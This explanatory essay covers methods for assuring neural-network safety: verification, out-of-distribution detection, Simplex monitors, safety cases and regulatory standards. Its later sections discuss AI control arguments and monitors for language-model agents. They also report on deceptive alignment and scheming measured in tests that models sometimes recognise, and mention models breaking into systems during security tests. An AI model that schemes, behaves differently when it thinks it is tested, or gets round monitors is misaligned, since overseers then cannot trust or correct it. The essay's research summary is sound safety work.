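Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. Testers can miss serious failures, and someone could hide a fault so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

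However, the world model may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a billion if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then the proof supports an overall limit of only about 1%, unless engineers can also limit the probability of harm when the model is wrong.

Supporters can reply that testing has the same weakness in a less visible form. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, any test result also relies on strong assumptions about future conditions. For example, people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the old safety record would no longer apply. Anyone who builds a world model has to state its assumptions about other drivers, so outsiders can examine, test and debate them.

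Stating an assumption is an advantage, but the assumption may still be false. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols rather than the world itself, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model, such as human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms like "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them.

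The proposal is most convincing where engineers already have good models. The motion of a drone follows well-understood physics, and engineers can put bounds on what they don't know, such as the strength of the wind. They have no comparable model of how millions of people will use a chatbot's answers. Modelling every relevant effect of such a system, as the proposal requires, is at least as hard as the original safety problem.

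### Do AI-written proofs change this?

AI is making proofs easier to produce. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition. It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

AI systems can also write long formal proofs, which a small checking program verifies step by step. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, people completed the original proof that seL4 works as specified, which took about 20 person-years. If AI can do much of this work, engineers will be able to prove properties of far more software, including the conventional programs that surround a neural network and the simple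 controllers that take over when the network fails.

The gain is smaller for networks themselves. A better search method can find proofs that today's verifiers miss, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case and cannot prove a false property. A better prover would not fix the road-sign networks, which need better training.

Even if proofs become easy to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. An AI system can draft a specification, and it may include cases that people overlook. But a checking program can confirm only that the proof matches the specification, not that the specification matches what people want. If an engineer forgets to include fog in R, the checker will accept a valid proof that does not cover fog.

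## Can a system recognise unfamiliar conditions and respond safely?

Engineers who can't show that a network works in fog can try to stop the system from operating there. They define an operating domain, detect when the system is leaving it, and hand control to something simpler.

Some cars already use this strategy on motorways. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, describes systems that take over driving on motorway-type roads. WP.29's *UN R157* (2022), an amendment to the international rules for these systems, raised their top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for minimal-risk manoeuvres, such as a controlled stop. When a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", and UNECE, the UN commission behind the rules, requires any on-board display the driver was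 using for something else to switch off.

Fully driverless vehicles have nobody to hand control to. The first global rules for them take effect in January 2027 and require rigorous testing, audited safety management and continuous monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The National Academies also use the earlier example of a car restricted to motorways, daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning and a map can establish whether the car is on a motorway, but it needs cameras to recognise fog. If a neural network interprets the images, the check that the car is within its operating domain can itself be wrong.

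A system can also meet unfamiliar inputs inside its operating domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives an example involving traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car developed for European roads. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training images may include too few examples for the network to learn it. The car therefore has to detect both departures from the domain and inputs that are unfamiliar to the network.

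### How detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In the simplest detectors, the score is 1 minus the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives its most likely label. A confidence of 97% gives a score of 0.03, and a confidence of 40% gives 0.60. Engineers hope that the network will have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

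Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the output layer. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data. It then scores a new input with features z by its distance from the nearest average:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how much features normally vary around their class average. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second. A simpler alternative measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

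A density model is a separate model that estimates p(x), how probable each input x is under the training distribution. The detector flags inputs with low p(x).

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues showed that such networks can agree on familiar data and differ elsewhere, so disagreement may indicate novelty. Researchers measure it with entropy, H, which for two labels is 0 bits if one label is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely:

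H(average prediction) = average H(individual predictions) + disagreement.

If every network gives both labels 50%, the average prediction and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit. The disagreement is the difference between the two entropies, which is zero because the networks agree that the image is ambiguous. If half the networks give the first label 99% and the other half give it 1%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

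### How well detectors do on benchmarks

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

How well a system detects unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the kind of novelty. "Far" novelties, such as close-up photographs of textures, look very different from the training data, while "near" novelties are new classes that resemble known ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares detectors for a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

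| Detector | AUROC, far novelty (%) | AUROC, near novelty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| Bounding boxes around training features | 95.1 | 78.6 |
| SCALE (confidence after rescaling internal activity) | 96.5 | 81.4 |

Even SCALE ranks a familiar image as stranger than a near novelty almost one time in five. Training on far more data has not closed the gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, the network trained on images and captions from the web, and compares each image with texts about things outside the known classes. Its method scored 96.7% on textures but 84.2% on a set of near novelties.

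*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. The kind of unfamiliar input explained 34% of the variation in detection performance (AUROC), and the particular pairing of detector and network explained another 21%. Training methods that raised a network's accuracy above the standard 76% slightly worsened detection on average.

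An engineer can't pick one detector that is best everywhere. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared about 40 methods and found none that was consistently best. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), one method excelled on inputs very different from the training data but was weaker on inputs closer to it, while others showed the opposite pattern.

Test results predict how a system will perform on the road only if the unfamiliar conditions in the test resemble those it will meet later. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends test data that represent what a model could meet in the real world, but the National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether the data do so.

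### Why detectors miss new things

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better tuning will not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because confidence scores and feature distances do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known label fits, and a feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual.

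In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with those of the cats. The National Academies call networks "lazy" in this sense. A network trained for motorway driving might represent a lorry with a loose load exactly like any other lorry, and no calculation on its features could then reveal the danger.

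Li and colleagues measured how much information the features lacked by training a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and new images. Even with features from a very large vision network, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% (100% is perfect) on a difficult set of new images that resembled the familiar ones. A nonlinear classifier might do better, but it too would need labelled examples of the new images in advance, which a real detector would not have.

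Confidence scores are an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images because they can be low for familiar images and high for new ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the network unsure of the label. The scores could hardly separate these photographs from new kinds of image, with an AUROC of about 60%. Networks were also confident about many new images. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors missed more than 60% of new ones on average.

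A confidence score can still be useful, because a driver cares more about whether the network is wrong than whether the image is new. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, the score distinguished correct answers from mistakes on familiar images with an AUROC of 84.8%. GRAM, one of the most consistent novelty detectors, achieved 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

Ensembles have a different problem, which is that their members may also come to agree on new inputs as the amount of familiar data grows. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a related method that represents uncertainty about a network's last layer. With more familiar data, the method became worse at detecting new classes, even though those classes were just as unfamiliar as before.

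Density models do not depend on a classifier's features, but they can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs did this with photographs of house numbers.

One reason is that the point with the highest density can be very atypical. Suppose images consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the numbers in a typical image add up to about 3,072, so an image made entirely of zeros has a density about e^(1,536), or 10⁶⁶⁷, times as high. Yet the all-zero image would practically never occur.

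Even a perfect density model is not always the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar values flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging only large values gives 92.1%, but engineers would have to know that new values tend to be larger.

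Developers could instead train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

### When detection is learnable

In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They assumed that future inputs come from the mixture

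(1 − π)·D_in + π·D_out,

where D_in produced the training data, D_out produces the new inputs, and π is the unknown share of new inputs. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's error approaches that of the best available detector for every permitted pair of distributions.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable if familiar and new inputs can come from any pair of distributions, unless all the available detectors divide inputs into familiar and new in the same way. The obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar images and 50% of new ones are blurred beyond recognition. If 0.1% of future images are new, about 95% of the blurred ones are familiar, so the detector should accept them. If 10% are new, about 85% of the blurred ones are new, so it should flag them. The training data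 contain no information about which case applies.

Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if all of these conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one available detector would flag it as new.
- The set of detectors has a finite VC dimension.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and new inputs can lie in any of them. For fully connected ReLU networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detecting the unfamiliar ones is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so learning may require far more data than anyone could collect.

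Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyses the case where every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. The number of examples needed to fill that region can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

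They also found that detection is learnable without such a gap if the distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Lack of overlap alone is not enough, even if any detector is allowed.

These results fit the benchmarks, since far novelties are more likely than near ones to be separated from familiar data by a gap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

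### Rare novelties and false alarms

Even a very good detector can be impractical if new inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is new, and a detector flags 95% of new inputs but also 5% of familiar ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are new and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 527 is real.

A car that processes ten images a second and wrongly flags one in twenty as unfamiliar would have a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it could not hand over control each time.

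A detector can have this problem even with a high AUROC. If the scores of familiar and new inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 99%, better than any in the table. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1 familiar input in 10,000 would reduce the false alarms to about 100, but the detector would then catch only 33 of the 100 new inputs.

Another option is to wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms on successive images were independent, the chance of three would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. But low sun or a dirty lens can affect hundreds of successive images, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

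False alarms do less harm when the response is mild, so a car can reasonably slow down far more often than it can make an emergency stop. The National Academies suggest that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach it for a better view, and give it a wide margin if it is new and looks able to move.

### Detecting change in a batch of inputs

Hodge and colleagues distinguish single unusual inputs from trends in sets of inputs. Engineers look for these trends with drift tests, which compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data.

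Suppose image brightness has a standard deviation of 1, and its average rises by 0.1. A random new image would be brighter than a random old one only 53% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 independent images, however, the average has a standard error of 0.01, so the rise is ten standard errors and almost impossible to miss. The same test would not reveal a single strange image, because even one that is 5 units brighter than average raises the batch average by only 0.0005.

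A drift test can detect a change, but it doesn't measure how much harm the change does. With a large enough batch, it can flag changes too small to matter. If white cars became more popular, the brightness of motorway images might change without affecting how well a network follows lanes. Yellow temporary lane markings might appear in only 1 image in 1,000 and barely affect the average, yet lead a car into roadworks. In Lee's study of the COVID-19 pandemic, drift tests flagged every task, including those where coverage barely changed and those where it collapsed.

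A drift test also misses concept shift, in which only the correct answers change. To measure the harm, engineers therefore need the correct answers for at least a random sample of the new inputs.

Flagging a change can also be the wrong aim. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a network to work on images from a new hospital, not just flag them as different. In one of their experiments, training a network to be unsure about unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%.

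### The Simplex architecture

A system that cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar conditions can still check whether it is able to reach a safe state. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018), Xiang, Musau and colleagues consider it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous system and recommend architectures that monitor the system during use.

Simplex, a well-known safety architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the fallback takes over. A safety proof has to cover only the monitor, the fallback and the physical system, so the advanced controller can be a neural network of any size.

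For the motorway car, the fallback might brake in a straight line. Suppose it decelerates at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs

0.5v + v²/12

metres to stop. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, that is about 127 metres. The network can drive as long as its next action leaves at least the required stopping distance clear. Such a state is recoverable, because the fallback can still prevent a collision with anything stationary ahead.

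The monitor must also switch in time. If the car enters a fog bank at 130 km/h and can see only 60 metres, detecting the fog at its edge is too late, even with a perfect detector. The car would hit a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead at about 102 km/h. It can stop within 60 metres only from 86 km/h or less, so it has to slow down before it reaches the fog. Handing over to a person takes even longer. A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over.

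Finally, the system can respond safely only if a safe action is available. A self-driving car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and it can pull onto the hard shoulder only if there is one and it is clear.

Simplex protects against bad decisions better than against bad perception. If the monitor relies on the driving network's estimate of how far ahead the road is clear, both can fail to detect the same lorry. An independent radar reduces this risk. The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. A car that can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 235 metres to stop from 130 km/h.

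A cautious monitor may switch to the fallback more often than necessary. Xiang and colleagues describe a monitor by Stanley Bak and colleagues that calculates, within tens of milliseconds, a set containing every state the system could reach in the near future. It can therefore leave the advanced controller in control in more situations than a monitor that uses only a fixed safe region calculated beforehand.

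### Language-model agents

Language-model agents that send emails, edit files and run programs often do not meet the conditions that Simplex requires, because many of their actions cannot be undone. For example, an agent cannot take back confidential information once a stranger has read it. Engineers also have no equation that identifies the states from which they could repair every consequence of an agent's actions.

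There may also be no good time to switch. A single command can delete a database in less than a second, while a subtle error in a program may do no visible harm for months. Stopping is not always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave both the old and new systems unusable.

The monitor is also hard to design, because no formula like the one for stopping distance identifies harmful text or code. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a person watched a learning agent and blocked dangerous actions. A model trained on the person's decisions then replaced the person and prevented harmful actions, but a learned monitor can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs.

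Developers can restore some of the missing conditions by limiting what an agent can do. Version control makes changes to files reversible, delaying outgoing emails gives people time to cancel them, and a separate copy of a database lets an agent make mistakes without damaging the original. These limits work only if every relevant action passes through them. A configuration error defeated them in the security tests that Anthropic examined. A simple conventional program can check for an unintended internet connection without having to judge whether what a model writes is harmful.

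## How are partial methods combined into a case for deployment?

A test, a proof or a monitor covers only part of what can go wrong with a neural network, so someone still has to judge whether the combined evidence justifies using it. In many industries, engineers set out this judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

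*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop". Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published example that gives evidence and claims that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but has no argument connecting the two.

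### A small case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built and tested in a simulator. They followed *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a procedure from the University of York that calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items. They considered two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian. The driver cannot counteract the second hazard, which they call "ghost braking".

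The safety case was large even though the operating domain was kept very small: single-lane rural roads with clear markings, clear weather with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A company that wanted to put a similar system into real cars could start with the top-level claim that the system does not expose anyone to unreasonable risk on rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. The company might support parts of this claim with the following evidence.

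| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption about future conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test images | The network misses few pedestrians on average | People, clothing, roads and cameras will occur in the same mixture as in the test |
| Simulated crossings at many speeds and angles | The car brakes in time | The list of situations is complete, and real sensors and brakes behave like the simulated ones |
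| Robustness certificates | Slight changes in pixel values do not hide a pedestrian | Real disturbances will be this small, and new images will be close to the certified ones |
| Tests of an out-of-distribution detector | The system recognises unfamiliar inputs | New things will look unfamiliar to the detector |
| Road trial with trained drivers | Serious failures are rare | The software and the traffic will stay much the same |
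| Records from cars in use | The company will notice if performance gets worse | Cars will record failures, and the company can react before many people come to harm |

The company can find further evidence for some of these assumptions. It can use traffic surveys to check the mixture of pedestrians, and weather records to estimate how often fog forms on rural roads. But surveys and records describe the past, and no evidence can prove that conditions that have held so far will hold while the cars are in use. The company can only state this as an assumption, give reasons for it, and specify which observations would show that it has become false.

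### Why two weak checks rarely make a strong one

As with Butler and Finelli's two programs, we can multiply the chances of failure for the rows of the table only if the failures are independent. Two checks that each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 would then both miss the same pedestrian only 1 time in 10,000. But if they always miss the same people, together they still miss 1 in 100, and the second check adds nothing.

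The true figure depends on how much harder some cases are than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a check misses pedestrian x, and suppose that both checks find the same cases hard but otherwise fail independently. The probability that both miss a randomly chosen pedestrian is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the 1 in 10,000. The second term is zero only if every pedestrian is equally hard to detect. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee derived this result in 1985 for separately written versions of a computer program.

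For example, suppose a hedge partly hides 1% of pedestrians. Each check misses 80% of these people and about 0.2% of everyone else, or about 1% of all pedestrians. Together, the checks miss 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the partly hidden people, and so about 0.64% of all pedestrians, or 1 in 156. That is 64 times the 0.01% they would miss if their errors were independent.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that engineers cannot easily work out how reliable each of two channels must be for the pair to meet a target, again because a hard input is likely to make both fail.

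Engineers can reduce the dependence by choosing checks with different weaknesses. If the second check has its own miss probability θ₂(x), the covariance of θ and θ₂ replaces the variance in the formula. Dark clothing makes people harder to see in camera images but hardly affects radar, so a camera and a radar may have a small covariance. Engineers have to test the two together to measure it. By the rule of three, showing that they jointly miss fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss.

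How engineers combine the checks also affects which errors the system makes. SMIRK brakes only if its network reports a pedestrian and an out-of-distribution detector accepts the image as familiar. In 158,066 verification images covering distances of up to 80 metres, the network alone raised 330 false alarms, about twice the permitted rate. Adding the detector reduced false alarms to 23, but the detector also rejected some images that contained pedestrians, so missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972.

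SMIRK's misses also tended to come close together, which makes them more dangerous than isolated misses. If each image had an independent 2% chance of a miss, about 0.4% of sequences of five images would contain two or more misses. In Borg and colleagues' results, 2.3% did.

Pieces of evidence can share a weakness. A company might use one collection of images to test the network, calibrate its prediction sets and choose the threshold for its out-of-distribution detector. If none of the images shows a wheelchair user, all three results can look good and still be wrong about wheelchair users.

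### What current standards require

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with faulty components and functions that fall short of their purpose. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes these standards as insufficient for self-driving cars. Regulators and standards bodies in several industries have written new documents for learned components.

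UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case. Its current third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In April 2026, the standard's committee scheduled a discussion of proposed changes, including an annex with an example safety case, according to the public meeting notice, CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a company can comply and still have an inadequate case.

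ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in road vehicles, mainly machine learning. ISO has already marked it for revision. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI and functional safety in all industries, but it is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. It published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA wrote the proposed rules in response to the EU's AI Act.

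The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows but does not require makers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

| Document | Data | Operating domain | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The safety case must consider inaccurate, incomplete or biased training, test and field data | If the system needs a structured environment, the safety case must rule out others | The company tracks safety indicators and revises the case |
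| ISO/PAS 8800 | Engineers validate and maintain data sets throughout their life | Engineers define the range of inputs the system must handle | Monitoring in use contributes evidence |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Discusses changes in data as a risk | Discusses complex and vaguely specified environments as a risk | Describes supervision by other components, but requires nothing |
| EASA guidance | Applicants document what the data must cover | Applicants define the operating domain | Applicants record data for continuing safety assessment |
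| FDA change plans | New data should represent current patients, with test data kept separate | Changes must stay within the device's intended use | Each change must pass tests specified in advance |

The FDA's approach differs most from the others because the agency approves a plan for changing a device as well as the device itself. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose network reads scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The protocol would specify how the company will collect images and retrain the network, and what accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

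If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The agency also recommends that test data generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data, so a device that works only at the training sites is less likely to pass. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the update procedures include monitoring the device in use and criteria for returning to an earlier version.

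This approach suits changes that a company can foresee. It helps less when a disease or medical practice changes unexpectedly, because the tests may no longer measure what matters. Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting them. In August, FDA (2026) was still inviting comments on basic questions about medical devices that use generative AI: how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

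### Keeping the case under review

No evidence can guarantee how the network will behave under future conditions, so a company needs to limit the harm that can occur before it discovers a false assumption. One way is staged deployment, described earlier. The company could first deploy the braking system in a hundred cars in one district, then in similar districts, and only later on roads with more traffic.

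Each stage needs a trigger for withdrawal, and the company should choose it before the stage begins, because once it has seen the results it could find a reason not to count a failure. Suppose the safety case assumes at most one late detection per 100,000 km, and the first hundred cars drive 200,000 km in total. The company should then expect at most about two late detections. If it decides to withdraw the system after six, the chance of withdrawal is at most about 1.7% if the assumption is correct, and about 81% if the true rate is four times the assumed maximum.

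A trigger also requires someone to notice the failures. When the braking system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver will usually brake in time, so there will be no accident to report. The cars therefore have to record every time the driver brakes sharply for something the system ignored. Engineers can enter these events in a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and the measures against them.

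The company can also withdraw the system from only some conditions. If most late detections happen near roadworks, it can exclude roadworks from the operating domain until it fixes the problem. California did something similar in 2026 when it banned robotaxis from freeways but not from other roads.

When engineers retrain the network, they must renew the argument for deployment, but they can reuse some of the evidence. The traffic surveys and brake tests still apply. The network's error rate, robustness certificates, stress tests and road record do not automatically carry over, because they were obtained with the old weights.

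### Safety cases for frontier language models

A pedestrian detector has one task, but people use a general language model for purposes that nobody can list beforehand. Lee and colleagues identify several other difficulties. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to measure errors against. And if a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may change without notice, so that the product's safety case no longer describes the system in use.

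Researchers have therefore begun with possible harms instead of intended uses. Those at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted an inability argument, that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks whatever people ask it to do. They have also drafted a control argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even if a model tried to cause it. Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. For instance, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, so nobody could then argue that those models lacked the ability to do so.

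A third approach is to compare a system with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system that evaluates tenders. For such a system, the claim might be that it is no worse than the current process. That is easier to test than absolute safety, but it offers little reassurance if nobody has measured how often the current process goes wrong.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, argue that most of this research focuses too much on release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. The top claim in their sketch of a safety case for a language model is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears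 to share its developers' goals. For each, it lists controls during development, at release and afterwards.

They also want developers to record the risk that remains after these controls, and to name who accepts it. As an example, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures come from tests, which models sometimes recognise. The tests also don't measure how often users will put a model in a situation where it might scheme, so a developer who accepts a rate under 1% does not yet know how much risk that is.

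Under a rule from British safety law, developers must reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule helps even when the severity of a possible harm seems infinite. But if the harm really is unlimited, no finite cost is out of proportion to it, so the rule seems to require developers either to keep spending on reducing the risk or not to release the model.

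### Can a safety case be more than paperwork?

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, can undermine a safety case. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had missed the danger that led to the fire.

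A developer that has already announced a release date has a strong incentive to find an argument that permits the release. Safety engineers call a safety case produced this way "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see the same worry in the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in a proper safety case, developers start with the first design decisions and gather evidence about risks from then on, so they can still change the system when the evidence is bad. This answers Greenblatt well if developers do start early, but they can also write the case at the end and describe it as the product of a long process.

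Another criticism is that safety cases rarely state how confident their readers should be. Feakins and colleagues note that the vast majority of analyses for frontier models are qualitative, which can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose a top claim depends on six smaller claims, and experts are 95% confident in each. Unless they know how their doubts are related, they can justify only 70% confidence that all six are true.

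Zhao and colleagues respond by calculating confidence with conservative Bayesian inference, the method described earlier for road tests. Its standard form assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes. It can quantify doubt about the failure rate under those conditions, but not about whether the conditions will last.

The most direct remedy for confirmation bias is to search for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim or argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this search central to Assurance 2.0, their method for writing safety cases. Reviewers ask how each step could be wrong, and the safety case's writers must either answer the doubt with evidence or record it as unresolved. Some AI researchers have proposed a separate "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities rejected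 risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases.

SMIRK's results contain a possible defeater. The system met all its numerical requirements, but Borg and colleagues also published results by group of pedestrians. Adding the out-of-distribution detector caused 2,762 more misses in the verification images, all of pedestrians within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were of one figure, a male construction worker. The miss rate for him rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the rate for the only adult woman in the images hardly changed.

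A rate of 3.8% is still below the permitted 7%, so someone checking only whether SMIRK met its requirements would have no reason to object. Someone looking for defeaters would ask whether the detector also rejects real road workers, who work close to traffic. A search for defeaters can find only the problems that someone thinks to look for, and this one was possible because the verification images happened to include a construction worker.
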